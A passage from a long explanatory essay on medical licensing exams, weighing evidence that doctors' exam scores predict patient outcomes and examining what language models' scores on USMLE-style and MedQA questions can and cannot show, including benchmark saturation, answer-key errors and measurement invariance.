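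These doctors had come straight from medical school, so neither residency training nor a choice of employer can explain the result. Posso and colleagues also examined an alternative explanation like Carmody's. They estimated how much each doctor improved birth outcomes and compared this with the doctor's exam score, sex, family background and medical school. Only the exam score was significantly related to the estimated improvement.

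In an older experiment, however, patients treated by a team from a higher-ranked training institution were no less likely to die. Doyle, Ewer and Wagner (2008), in *Returns to Physician Human Capital*, studied a veterans' hospital that randomly assigned nearly 30,000 patients to teams from two institutions, one ranked well above the other. The ranking drew partly on ABIM statistics, according to the registry entry Doyle and colleagues filed in 2016. The higher-ranked team's patients did have stays 10 to 25 per cent shorter and cheaper.

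This weakens Carmody's explanation, because if better training explained the Pennsylvania result, it should have saved lives here too. It is also a problem for defenders of the exam, since a higher-ranked programme presumably recruits higher scorers, and they didn't save more lives either. However, only two institutions took part, and the whole team, including its senior doctors, may matter more than its newest members' scores.

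The largest estimate comes from Chile, where the licensing exam has a 180-question multiple-choice paper and a practical part that few candidates fail. Many foreign-trained doctors began sitting the exam in the 2010s, and the pass rate fell from 92 per cent in 2009 to 58 per cent in 2018. Atal, Larroucau and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ Occupational Licensing and the Quantity-Quality Trade-Off*, used this influx to estimate how death rates in public hospitals respond when the quality of their doctors, inferred from their exam scores, changes for reasons outside the hospital's control. A fall of one standard deviation in average quality raised in-hospital death rates by 21 per cent.

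That figure isn't comparable with Pennsylvania's 6 per cent, because it describes a drop in the average score of a hospital's whole medical staff, which better-scoring colleagues can't offset. The estimate also assumes that the newcomers affected death rates only through their number and quality. If some of them struggled at first with an unfamiliar health system, the estimate would wrongly attribute any resulting deaths to their exam scores.

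### The candidates who never practised

All the American studies lack data on candidates who never pass the USMLE, because those candidates never get a licence and so have no patients. The studies therefore compare good scores with adequate ones, although the board has to decide whether a score is adequate.

Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it makes a test look less useful than it is. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 20 points among everyone who sits an exam but only 15 among those who go on to practise. If an extra 15 points multiplies the odds of a patient's death by 0.94, an extra 20 points multiplies them by:

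0.94^(20/15) ≈ 0.92

A one-point difference in score means the same in both groups, but scores vary more among candidates as a whole. Abulela and colleagues therefore think that their result understates the true link. Selection may hide some of the link in another way, because a hospital that hires a doctor with a poor score has probably seen some other strength in her.

The correction assumes that the trend continues below the pass mark, but American data can't show whether it does. British data come closer to showing this, because doctors in Britain take their main postgraduate exams after they have started to practise, and those who fail usually carry on working as doctors.

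### Sanctions against British doctors

Wakeford and colleagues linked the results of two such exams, one for general practice and one for hospital medicine, to the public register of the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors. The register shows who has received a warning, accepted restrictions, or lost the right to practise, temporarily or permanently. About 1.6 per cent of all doctors on the register had at least one of these sanctions during the study period. Each exam includes multiple-choice papers and a clinical test, in which candidates see actors playing patients (general practice) or examine real patients (hospital medicine). The researchers used only the results of each doctor's first attempt.

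Sanctioned doctors had scored well below other doctors on all five tests. On average across the tests, the odds of a sanction were about 12 times as high for a doctor at the 2.5th percentile as for one at the 97.5th. For the general practice knowledge test, the modelled risk of a sanction was about 4.1 per cent at the lower of these scores and 0.4 per cent at the higher. About 96 in 100 of even the weakest scorers therefore had no sanction, so the exam would be a poor way to identify individual offenders.

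Both kinds of test predicted sanctions, but the clinical tests predicted them more strongly when the researchers considered both kinds together. An odds ratio further below 1 means a stronger link.

| Test | Main format | Odds ratio per standard deviation, alone | Allowing for the other parts of the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| General practice, knowledge | Multiple choice | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| General practice, clinical | Acted patients | 0.50 | 0.57 |
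| Hospital medicine, Part 1 | Multiple choice | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Hospital medicine, Part 2 | Multiple choice | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Hospital medicine, clinical | Mostly real patients | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The last column depends on estimated scores for doctors who had not taken every part. Among the 20,299 who had taken all three parts of the hospital exam, Part 1 had almost no predictive value once the model included the other two (odds ratio 1.007). Wakeford and colleagues attribute this mainly to restriction of range, since those doctors had all passed Part 1, and partly to the overlap between Parts 1 and 2. Taken at face value, though, the clinical tests' better predictions count against the USMLE's decision to drop the only part of its exam that used actors as patients.

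The risk of a sanction also fell steadily as scores rose, and there was no score above which it stopped falling. If a few very weak doctors had accounted for all the sanctions, the risk would have dropped steeply among the lowest scores and then levelled off. Wakeford and colleagues explain the linear relationship by the variety of medical work. Some tasks need only basic knowledge and others need a great deal, so each gain in knowledge lets a doctor do a few more of them safely. On this account, a pass mark is a practical convenience, because doctors just above and just below it hardly differ.

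Doctors who took the general practice knowledge test at least two years before their sanction also scored about three quarters of a standard deviation below average. This makes it less likely that being under investigation caused the low scores. Differences in sex, ethnicity and country of training explained some of the gap between sanctioned doctors and the rest, but the gap remained within each group.

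### Knowledge, diligence or reasoning

The British result is somewhat surprising, because the GMC sanctions doctors for dishonesty and criminal convictions as well as bad medicine, and multiple-choice questions about medicine don't test honesty. The register doesn't give the reasons for each sanction, so Wakeford and colleagues couldn't separate sanctions for bad medicine from the rest. They suggest that conscientiousness affects both exam scores and sanctions, because a doctor careful enough to study for months may also be more likely to check a dose or admit a mistake.

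The same explanation could account for much of the link between exam scores and patient deaths. Doctors with high scores may save more patients because they reason well, know more facts, or are more diligent about going back to check blood results. The lottery in Colombia assigned doctors at random, but it can't separate the effects of these traits because it didn't vary them independently.

The evidence from Colombia gives a hint of what the better scorers did differently. On average they gave no more antenatal appointments than their colleagues, but they gave more to the mothers whose age, history and circumstances put them at greatest risk. Deciding which patient needs an extra visit is closer to clinical reasoning than to recall, although a doctor might do the same by following a memorised list of risk factors.

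Another limitation of the Pennsylvania studies is that their measure averages all three Steps, so some of the link could come from the computer simulations in Step 3 rather than the multiple-choice questions. Gray's study avoids this problem, but it also used total scores. To find out whether reasoning matters, researchers would need to score recall and patient-based questions separately and see which score better predicts patient survival.

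A licensing board doesn't need that answer because it licenses the whole doctor. A score that reflects diligence as well as knowledge is still useful to the board, whether or not such a score is useful for judging a language model. But the board must assume that future candidates will resemble past ones. If students found a way to raise their scores without learning more medicine or working harder, the link between scores and patients' survival could weaken.

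## How language models score on licensing questions

Outside researchers can't give a language model the real USMLE, because its live questions are secret. When a developer reports a score "on the USMLE", the model has usually answered either MedQA or the few hundred sample questions that the USMLE programme publishes for candidates.

### What MedQA is

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced MedQA in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* to test whether a computer program could find and combine facts from medical textbooks. They say its 12,723 English questions come from real and mock medical board examinations, but the only sources they list for these questions are three test-preparation sites, Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. In *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, a study by NBME staff, Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) confirm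 that MedQA includes some published USMLE sample questions but that the vast majority came from such sites. MedQA's difficulty may therefore differ from that of the real examination.

Nearly all the questions describe a patient (98 in a random sample of 100). In one, a 27-year-old man has had pain when urinating for three days. He recently had unprotected sex on a trip, and his urine contains white blood cells but grows no bacteria. The model has to pick the most likely cause from chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis.

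To comply with fair-use rules, Jin and colleagues shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option from each question at random, leaving four. A blind guess is therefore right 25 per cent of the time, and the deletion must sometimes have removed the most tempting wrong option.

The test set contains 1,273 questions. A researcher gives the model each question with its options labelled A to D, compares the chosen letter with the answer key, and reports the percentage correct. There is no pass mark. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) uses the test set in this way, but states that it was chosen for a controlled comparison and not as a comprehensive measure of clinical reasoning.

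Grading software can make mistakes even when it only has to read the letter of a model's answer. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and found that the software sometimes marked right answers wrong because the model had ignored the formatting instructions. Llama 4 Maverick scores 43.3 per cent on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), but Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested it with 13 other models and none scored below 67.5 per cent. The two teams used different selections of MedQA questions, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 24 points. Another model on the leaderboard, Command R+, scores 2.65 per cent, far worse than blind guessing, and Vals AI notes that it sometimes left out the letter of its answer.

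### From 37 per cent to a claimed 100

In 2020 the best program that Jin and colleagues tried got 36.7 per cent of the English test questions right, hardly better than the 36.1 per cent they got from a search engine matching words in textbooks. By December 2022 Google's Flan-PaLM had reached 67.6 per cent. Its successor, Med-PaLM 2, had a reported score of 86 per cent in 2023. A table of best results in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) lists 2024 scores of 91 per cent for Google's Med-Gemini, which could search the web, and 96 per cent for a general-purpose model.

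Companies selling medical AI have claimed higher scores. OpenEvidence (2023), which makes a search engine for doctors, announced the first score above 90 per cent on the USMLE, and OpenEvidence (2025) announced "a perfect 100%". Roger (2023), in *OpenEvidence's gen AI bests ChatGPT, Med-PaLM 2 on US medical licensing exam*, reports that the 2023 score came from the official sample questions. That score therefore isn't directly comparable with Google's MedQA scores.

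Other companies soon matched the perfect score. Trust AI, a dental software company, says in *Isaac OneHealth Achieves Perfect 100% on Medical Licensing Examination* (2025) that it used the same 324 questions as OpenEvidence. Dendritic Health reports 100 per cent on sets of 94, 109 and 122 questions, one for each Step. Yaneva and colleagues counted nearly the same numbers of sample questions without pictures in early 2023: 93, 108 and 124. The claims therefore seem to rest on about 325 public questions, roughly a third as many as a doctor answers in all three Steps. Trust AI is wrong to call its questions the examination's "most challenging", because NBME's researchers found the Step 1 and Step 2 CK samples about as hard as the real examination and the Step 3 sample easier.

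A model that answers all 324 questions correctly could still have an error rate of up to about 3/324, or 0.9 per cent, on similar questions (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). This assumes that the model was not trained on the questions, which had been public for three years by 2025. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*, OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, agrees that a USMLE score is not the best way to judge the product in a clinic. He also says that GPT-5 scored 97 per cent in the company's own test, which would be about ten fewer correct answers.

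### Why 60 per cent is not a pass

News reports that AI had passed the licensing examination began in January 2023, when the best-known model was ChatGPT 3.5. For *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) had tested it on sample questions published in 2022, after its training data ended. They concluded that it performed "at or near the passing threshold", which they took to be about 60 per cent, on all three Steps.

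That conclusion depends on how they treated "indeterminate" responses, in which ChatGPT did not clearly commit to an answer. Suppose a candidate faces 100 questions, answers 65 and gets 36 right. She has 55 per cent of her answers right but only 36 per cent of the examination. Kung and colleagues reported both kinds of score:

| Examination | Indeterminate responses left out | Indeterminate responses counted as wrong |
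|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 55.8% | 36.1% |
| Step 2 CK | 59.1% | 56.9% |
| Step 3 | 61.3% | 55.7% |

The USMLE marks unanswered questions as wrong. Yaneva and colleagues point out that ChatGPT scored below 60 per cent on every Step when its answers are marked this way. They also quote Kung's team as saying ChatGPT was "comfortably within the passing range", but in the published article Kung's team wrote that it "approaches" that range.

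The 60 per cent figure is only a rough guide. Each candidate gets one of several versions of the examination, and some are slightly harder than others. NBME builds them to the same plan and then adjusts the scores statistically, a process called equating, so that candidates aren't penalised for getting a harder version. Nobody has equated the sample questions or MedQA with a live examination, so 60 per cent on either could correspond to a pass or a fail.

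Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023) found in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?* that ChatGPT's score depended heavily on which questions it was given. It got 64.4 per cent of NBME's Step 1 sample questions right but only 44 per cent of a set of Step 1 practice questions from AMBOSS. For Step 2 the scores were 57.8 and 42 per cent. They took the 64.4 per cent as equivalent to a pass for a third-year medical student. Judged on the AMBOSS questions, the same model would have failed.

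The USMLE programme responded in February 2023 that there was "insufficient evidence" that AI could pass (USMLE, 2023). It noted that researchers had left out questions with pictures or heart sounds and the computer simulations in Step 3. It also said it would not be surprised if models improved dramatically, and they have since done so. The missing material and the lack of equating are still reasons not to call a score on sample questions a pass, but a model that gets 95 per cent right has far more room for error than one that gets 60 per cent.

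### The study by NBME staff

Yaneva and colleagues, who had access to candidates' results on the sample questions, ran the most careful of these early tests. Between February and March 2023 they put all 377 sample questions to ChatGPT 3.5 word for word, each in a new session. They went through the full set three times. Two people marked each response and counted it as right only if ChatGPT gave the keyed answer as the single correct one.

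| Examination | Questions | Correct in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Questions with inconsistent results | Average correlation with candidates' success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 120 | 60.8%, 64.2%, 64.2% | 26 | 0.22 |
| Step 2 CK | 120 | 70.8%, 67.5%, 71.7% | 23 | 0.23 |
| Step 3 | 137 | 59.1%, 58.4%, 63.5% | 27 | 0.03 |

They judged the results consistent with passing Step 1 and Step 2 CK, at least on the multiple-choice part. They did not conclude the same for Step 3, because its sample questions were easier than usual and the study left out the simulations. (They mention only one Step 3 round below 60 per cent, but their table shows two.) Even on the first two Steps, ChatGPT did much worse than typical first-time candidates from accredited American schools, who average about two standard deviations above the pass mark.

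On 76 of the 377 questions, or 20 per cent, ChatGPT was right in some rounds and wrong in others. Its total score hardly changed between rounds because the gains and losses largely cancelled out. But a student or patient who asks one of these questions once could get either a right or a wrong answer, and Yaneva and colleagues observed that ChatGPT seemed equally confident whether it was right or wrong.

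Newer models' scores still vary with the order of the answer options. Warner and colleagues ran most of their multiple-choice sets three times, shuffling the options in two of the runs. On one small set, Grok 4's scores spanned 11 percentage points when the order changed and 2 when it stayed the same. Smaller models tended to be more sensitive to the order than larger ones.

In the NBME study, ChatGPT was weakest in practice-based learning, which covers statistics, epidemiology, research ethics and regulation. It got about a third of these questions right, compared with two thirds of the rest. It did surprisingly well on the 52 questions that came with a picture or graph, although it received only the text. In the first round it correctly answered 41 per cent of those in Step 1, 75 per cent in Step 2 CK and 46 per cent in Step 3. Sometimes it described a graph it had never received. Some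 of these questions may not need their pictures, and Yaneva and colleagues suggest testing whether students can also answer them from the text alone.

### Are the same questions hard for people and machines?

The last column of the table shows the correlation between the proportion of candidates who got each question right and whether ChatGPT did. If ChatGPT tended to miss the same questions as people, these correlations should be clearly positive. Yaneva and colleagues call them modest at best, and see them as consistent with the view that different things are difficult for people and machines.

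When examiners interpret a score, they assume that test-takers all tend to find the same questions hard. A student who gets 65 per cent has probably missed mostly hard questions, so her supervisor can assume that she knows the basics. If a model is as likely to miss easy questions as hard ones, the same score doesn't show that it knows the basics.

But the first two correlations are less weak than they look, because a single right or wrong answer is a crude measure. Take a student whose chance of getting each question right exactly equals the proportion of candidates who do. Suppose that proportion averages 0.65 across the questions, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The expected correlation between her answers and the candidates' success is then:

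0.15 / √(0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 0.31

So with these invented figures, even a student who finds the same questions hard as everyone else does would reach only about 0.31. ChatGPT's 0.22 and 0.23 are not far below that. Its 0.03 for Step 3 is far below, but the Step 3 sample may contain mostly easy questions, which would leave little variation in difficulty to detect. A comparison with individual students' answers would settle the matter, but the study doesn't report one.

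Other tests of ChatGPT found a clearer link between how hard a question is for people and how well ChatGPT does on it. Gilson and colleagues found that it got nine of the 14 easiest AMBOSS questions for Step 1 right and none of the nine hardest. *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT’s Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions* reports 57.7 per cent correct on AMBOSS questions for Step 2 CK, and a correlation of −0.285 between a question's difficulty and ChatGPT's success, meaning that ChatGPT tended to do worse on harder questions. Human difficulty therefore seems to have predicted this model's errors, but only weakly.

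Repeating the comparison with a current model would be hard, because a model that gets 95 per cent right would miss only about 19 of the 377 sample questions, too few to show much of a pattern. The length of a model's reasoning can also be a sign of difficulty. Warner and colleagues found that models that write out their reasoning tend to write more on questions they get wrong, but this doesn't show whether people would struggle with the same questions.

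### When the answer key is wrong

When a model gets nearly every question right, some of its remaining "mistakes" may be errors in the answer key. Medical students who checked questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) found such an error in a question set called MedExQA. The question asked which cranial nerve is associated with chewing, and the key gave the ninth. The fifth nerve controls the chewing muscles, so a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

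Other keys are merely debatable. Vals AI reproduces a MedQA question about a 71-year-old woman who has been tired for eight months. Her haemoglobin and creatinine are normal, and her alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme from liver and bone, is 100 units per litre. The key is a test that helps show whether a raised level comes from the liver. But many laboratories would call 100 normal, and a doctor who agreed might reasonably choose a ferritin test instead, because iron deficiency can cause tiredness before it causes anaemia.

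Google had clinicians recheck MedQA for *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024). The clinicians answered each question, then saw the official answer and judged whether it was wrong. They also flagged questions that lacked information or had more than one defensible answer. Their agreement on whether the official answer was wrong was about 90 per cent for questions that Med-Gemini had answered correctly and 81 per cent for those it had missed. Some of the model's errors were therefore probably on questions that doctors also dispute.

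Suppose the answer key for MedQA's test set is wrong on 3 per cent of the questions, or about 38 of the 1,273. A doctor who answered every question correctly would score 97 per cent. A model could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key, which would suggest that it had learned the key rather than the medicine.

In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Strasser, 2026), reviewers judged three of 114 practice questions for the Swiss licensing examination, about 3 per cent, too imprecise. The true proportion could be higher or lower. The reviewers examined only questions that the two best models had got wrong, so they could have missed other imprecise ones.

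Models can help find errors in answer keys. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked at questions that all 12 of their main models had missed and flagged those on which at least eight had chosen the same answer. This narrows the search, but a doctor still has to check each flagged question, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

### When the leading models all score about 95 per cent

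A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the highest attainable mark that it can no longer rank them. Vals AI stopped running MedQA on new models for this reason. When it archived the leaderboard in April 2026, OpenAI's o1 was first with 96.52 per cent, followed by GPT 5.1 with 96.38 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37. The gap between first and third is about three of the 2,000 questions Vals AI used. The official test set has only 1,273 questions, so some of the 2,000 must come from MedQA's training and development sets.

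Chance alone could produce such gaps. The 95 per cent margin of error for a score of 96 per cent on 2,000 questions is:

1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 2,000) ≈ 0.009

The margin of error is 0.9 percentage points either way, while only 1.1 points separate first place from twelfth. The ranking is also a poor measure of progress, because newer models rank below o1, which dates from 2024. OpenEvidence claimed in 2023 that single-point differences on the USMLE questions were highly important, but one point on roughly 325 sample questions is about three answers.

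MedQA scores still distinguish between weaker models. Only 13 of the 95 models on Vals AI's list score above 95 per cent, although Vals AI says that almost all recent models do. The models that Warner and colleagues tested averaged 78.4 per cent. The scores could therefore help a hospital choose a small model to run on its own computers.

Models have more room to improve on harder question sets. In November 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal reported that Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied for the best score on MedQA, at 94.7 per cent. They also tested the models on MedBullets, 303 questions in the style of Steps 2 and 3 that appeared online from April 2022 onwards. Every model scored lower on it, by 5.5 to 16.2 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna led with 89.1 per cent and Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 87.8, a difference of about four questions. The MedBullets questions may be harder, or the models may have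 seen fewer of them in training.

MedXpertQA, a set of specialist-level questions, is harder still, and the models in Warner's study averaged about 24 per cent on it. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* lists a score of 56 per cent for GPT-5 on the text questions, compared with 43 per cent for human experts who were not yet licensed.

Models that score similarly on a harder examination can still differ in other ways. NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares Gemma-4-31B-IT, a model small enough for a hospital to run itself, with OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol. It describes the two as on a par on MedXpertQA's text questions, but Gemma as far behind on tests that grade written replies in health conversations.

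## Whether the argument made for doctors carries over to language models

Suppose a medical graduate and a language model each answer 95 per cent of the same licensing questions correctly. A hospital that wants to use either of them has to infer from that score how well it would do with patients. The measurement theorist Kane divided this inference into four steps, which *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for medical educators, explains. Scoring assumes that the mark reflects what the test-taker did. Generalising assumes that the total would be much the same on other questions of the same kind. Extrapolating assumes that a high scorer will also do well in real life. Deciding assumes that all this is reason enough to act, for instance by granting a licence.

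Each step needs its own evidence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies Kane's method to AI benchmarks and repeats his comparison of the steps to the spans of a bridge, which fails if any one span fails, however strong the others are.

### From a score to a decision

Scoring is the easiest step to defend for doctors, because they all sit the examination under the same time limit and a computer records their answers. It is nearly as easy to defend for models, except that developers have no shared rules for giving the test. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on a "low" reasoning setting and treated any reply other than a single letter as a failure to follow instructions. Another team might let the same models reason at length or search the web, and the scores would then differ for reasons unrelated to medicine.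 A careful tester can fix this by stating the rules and checking the marking software.

Generalising from a score is harder, and Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient to support it: the questions are independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they are drawn independently from a single population of questions; and there are enough of them. The USMLE keeps its live questions secret and selects them according to a published plan, so it comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions for doctors. MedQA has enough questions, but anyone can download them, so a model may have been trained on them. Most of the questions came from test-preparation sites, and a high score generalises, at best, to other questions like those on such sites.

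A model's score can change on new test material. Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure for collecting them. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new photographs, though their ranking stayed the same. Newer models had had more time to adapt to the old set, yet their scores dropped less, so Recht's team attributed the drop to slight differences between the two sets of photographs. A hospital may need only a ranking to choose between two models, but it can't learn from the ranking how often the better one will be wrong.

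The arguments for doctors and for models differ most in the step of extrapolating from scores to practice. For doctors, this step rests on studies linking scores to patients' survival, and on the supervised ward work and practical examinations that nearly every candidate has completed. A developer can train a model to answer examination questions without any ward work or practical examinations, so the model's score isn't evidence that it can take a good history, even if it can.

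One possible reply is that abilities are correlated in models too, since those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this pattern in a large set of benchmark results. When he used the kind of statistical model that psychologists use for human abilities, a single factor dominated, and it seemed to reflect mainly the size of the language model. Larger models are better at most things, so a hospital has some reason to expect a high scorer on MedQA to beat a very small model at other clinical tasks. But size helps much less in choosing among the leading models, and it doesn't show whether any of them is good enough at those tasks.

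The results were similar for the ranking that Luo and colleagues produced from examination questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, it agreed at 0.48 with the preferences of expert users who compared how 21 of the models answered medical questions. For summarising clinical notes, the figure was −0.28 across 14 models, which could easily be due to chance.

The last step is deciding how to act on the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka, again following Kane, say that a rule for doing this should reflect the benefits and drawbacks of acting, treat different groups fairly and do no harm to the wider system. Boards set the USMLE's pass marks for new doctors who will work under supervision, so if a board licenses someone unsuitable, senior colleagues have a chance to notice. A model can reach thousands of patients in its first week, and it may make the same mistake with all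 of them. Its developer can also replace it with a new version under the same name. There is no reason to think that a pass mark chosen for supervised new doctors suits a model.

### Does a question measure the same thing in both?

People often skip these steps and compare scores directly, saying that a model performed "at the level of" a doctor. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), who urge researchers to stop giving human tests to AI, compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead.

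A direct comparison requires measurement invariance, which means that an item relates to ability in the same way in both groups. If a doctor and a model have the same ability, they should have the same chance of answering any given item correctly:

P(answer | ability, group) = P(answer | ability)

Testing specialists check this with item response models, which estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item on a single scale. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024), a comparison of people and AI systems at answering questions, gives the simplest version:

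P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent.

Here is an example with two invented items. Item A describes an old man with pneumonia whose only obvious symptom is confusion. Item B describes a rare inherited disease with all of its textbook signs. Doctors see patients like the one in A every winter and may never meet one like the patient in B. A model that has learned from textbooks might find B easier. Suppose the average doctor and the average model both have an ability of 0, and the difficulties are as follows:

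| Item | Difficulty for doctors | Average doctor's chance | Difficulty for models | Average model's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, common illness | −1 | 73% | +1 | 27% |
| B, rare disease | +1 | 27% | −1 | 73% |

Both can expect to get one of the two items right, but the same score has a different meaning. If an average doctor gets exactly one right, the probability that it was the common illness is:

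(0.73 × 0.73) / (0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27) ≈ 0.88

For the average model it is only 0.12. The comparison also depends on the mix of items. If the examiner replaces A with a second item like B, the doctor's expected score falls from 1 to 0.54 and the model's rises from 1 to 1.46, although neither has become better or worse at medicine.

Luo and colleagues use a fuller version of the formula, in which each item also has a discrimination, *a*, that measures how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

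P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(ability − difficulty))

If *a* is 2, someone one point above the item's difficulty has an 88 per cent chance of getting it right, and someone one point below has a 12 per cent chance. If *a* is 0.2, the chances are 55 and 45 per cent. An examiner could therefore learn a great deal about a doctor from an item and almost nothing about a model, even if the item is equally hard for both.

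### What researchers find when they check

Sühr and colleagues give an example from a personality questionnaire. Among 470 people, open-mindedness explained about 36 per cent of the variation in answers to the statement "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". When GPT-4 completed the questionnaire 100 times, the same trait explained about 6 per cent. This is weak evidence about medical questions, which, unlike personality items, have right answers. The 100 runs also came from one model, and the researchers had to drop 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items because GPT-4 never varied its answers to them.

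Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They used two Israeli tests that do have right answers: a 22-question school chemistry test and 40 quantitative questions from a university entrance examination. They gave each test 20 times to six chatbots, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They then looked for questions that chatbots and people with similar scores on the rest of the test had different chances of answering correctly.

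The stricter of their two methods flagged ten items in each test, some favouring the chatbots and others favouring people. In chemistry the average scores were close, at 71 per cent for students and 76 per cent for chatbots, but scores on single questions could differ widely. On a question about a diagram of particles in a solution, 92 per cent of students were right, compared with 48 per cent of chatbot attempts. On one that required keeping track of a solution's concentration through several steps, 43 per cent of students were right, compared with 92 per cent of chatbot attempts.

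The details need some caution. One of the flagged chemistry items separated strong students from weak ones so poorly that the researchers' own final rule would exclude it. Their two methods also disagree about which group is favored on each of the 20 items, probably because one set of labels is reversed; the raw chemistry scores fit the stricter method. 20 runs of one chatbot also resemble each other far more than 20 students do. Even so, gaps of more than 40 percentage points in both directions are hard to explain if every question measured the same thing in both groups.

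Other researchers have compared how difficult whole sets of questions are for people and for models. In college algebra, *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) found that difficulty estimates based on GPT-3.5's answers correlated at 0.87 with those based on people's answers. The correlation was 0.78 for GPT-4, a stronger model. So questions can have roughly the same order of difficulty for models as for people, at least in some subjects.

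They do less well at matching the actual difficulty. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a case in which the typical error was 1.90 points, for items whose true difficulties ran only from −2 to 2. An error that large could make a question that 73 per cent of average candidates get right look like one that 29 per cent get right. The paper also reports that ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national examination in Brazil.

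Luo and colleagues took 1,100 medical questions from MedQA and two similar sets, divided equally among 11 topics. They kept only the 645 that seemed to measure a single ability within their topic, including just 31 of the 100 on communication skills, and fitted item response models to these. The fitted models predicted whether a new language model would answer a new question correctly, and were right 83.3 per cent of the time. This is decent evidence of a stable pattern, though the researchers don't compare the result with the accuracy of a simple rule, such as predicting that a model will answer correctly whenever most others do.

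They also found that most models did worse as questions got harder, but four of the 15 weakest did not. One of these, a version of Code Llama, got 9.6 per cent of the easy questions right and 13.7 per cent of the medium ones. At the top of the ranking, GPT-5 followed this pattern, but codex-mini, another strong model, did better on easy questions (98.1 per cent) than on extremely easy ones (88.5 per cent).

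No people took this test, so "easy" here means easy for other language models, and the study can't show whether the questions work the same way for doctors. The closest medical evidence comes from NBME staff, who compared ChatGPT with real candidates and found that a question's difficulty for people only weakly predicted whether ChatGPT would get it right.

A lack of invariance matters less as scores rise. A model that scores 98 per cent misses only two questions in a hundred, so whichever they are, it is unlikely to have a large gap in the basic medicine that the questions cover.

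### Reasons to use the questions anyway

Licensing-style questions have practical advantages that no other medical test of AI fully matches. Gong, Bang and colleagues, in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and classed 21 as tests of knowledge. They say benchmarks are appealing because they are low-cost, objectively scored and repeatable, and because doctors already know what it means to pass a licensing examination. Licensing-style questions also cover far more of medicine than a developer could by paying doctors to grade a few dozen long conversations.

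Poor performance on multiple-choice questions can also rule a model out. If a model often picks the wrong treatment when given all the relevant findings, it is unlikely to do better with a patient who forgets to mention some of them. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski asks what people would have said if OpenEvidence's system had done badly on the licensing questions instead of scoring 100 per cent. Some would have dismissed the examination as unrealistic, and others would have treated the result as a weakness to fix. The second group would have been right, unless the low score was due to formatting. The weakness would matter less in a model used only to summarise notes, which may not require the same knowledge.

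A test can reliably identify some unsafe models even if passing it is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a hospital is considering 100 models, of which ten are safe for a particular job. All ten pass the test by scoring above 90 per cent, but so do 60 of the 90 unsafe ones. The test removes 30 unsafe models with almost no effort, but only ten of the 70 that pass, or 14 per cent, are safe. If models improve at examinations without becoming safer, and 88 of the unsafe ones now pass, the test removes only two. Something like this has happened with MedQA among the leading models.

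### The case against, and the charge of a double standard

The main objection is that people claim more than the task supports. Raji, Daneshjou and Alsentzer (2025) argued in the journal NEJM AI that examination benchmarks distract from clinical ability. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* reports their argument that the questions leave out the complexity of real cases, can't assess different kinds of clinical task, and reflect what doctors know but not what nurses and other staff know. The article also cites a review in which only 5 per cent of studies of medical language models used real patient data, and very few tested models on jobs such as writing prescriptions or summarising conversations.

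Raji told Science News that optimism based on examination scores was already leading people to try these systems on real patients. She thinks researchers rely on examinations because they are "just the most available medical tests out there". She would rather build tests from the questions people ask these systems, hospitals' records of how staff use them, and deliberate attempts to make them fail.

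New hospitalists' scores on their certification examination modestly predicted their patients' deaths, so she goes too far when she says that multiple-choice questions don't indicate even how real doctors perform. Her argument about models doesn't depend on that claim, because the questions could predict doctors' performance well and still fail to predict a model's.

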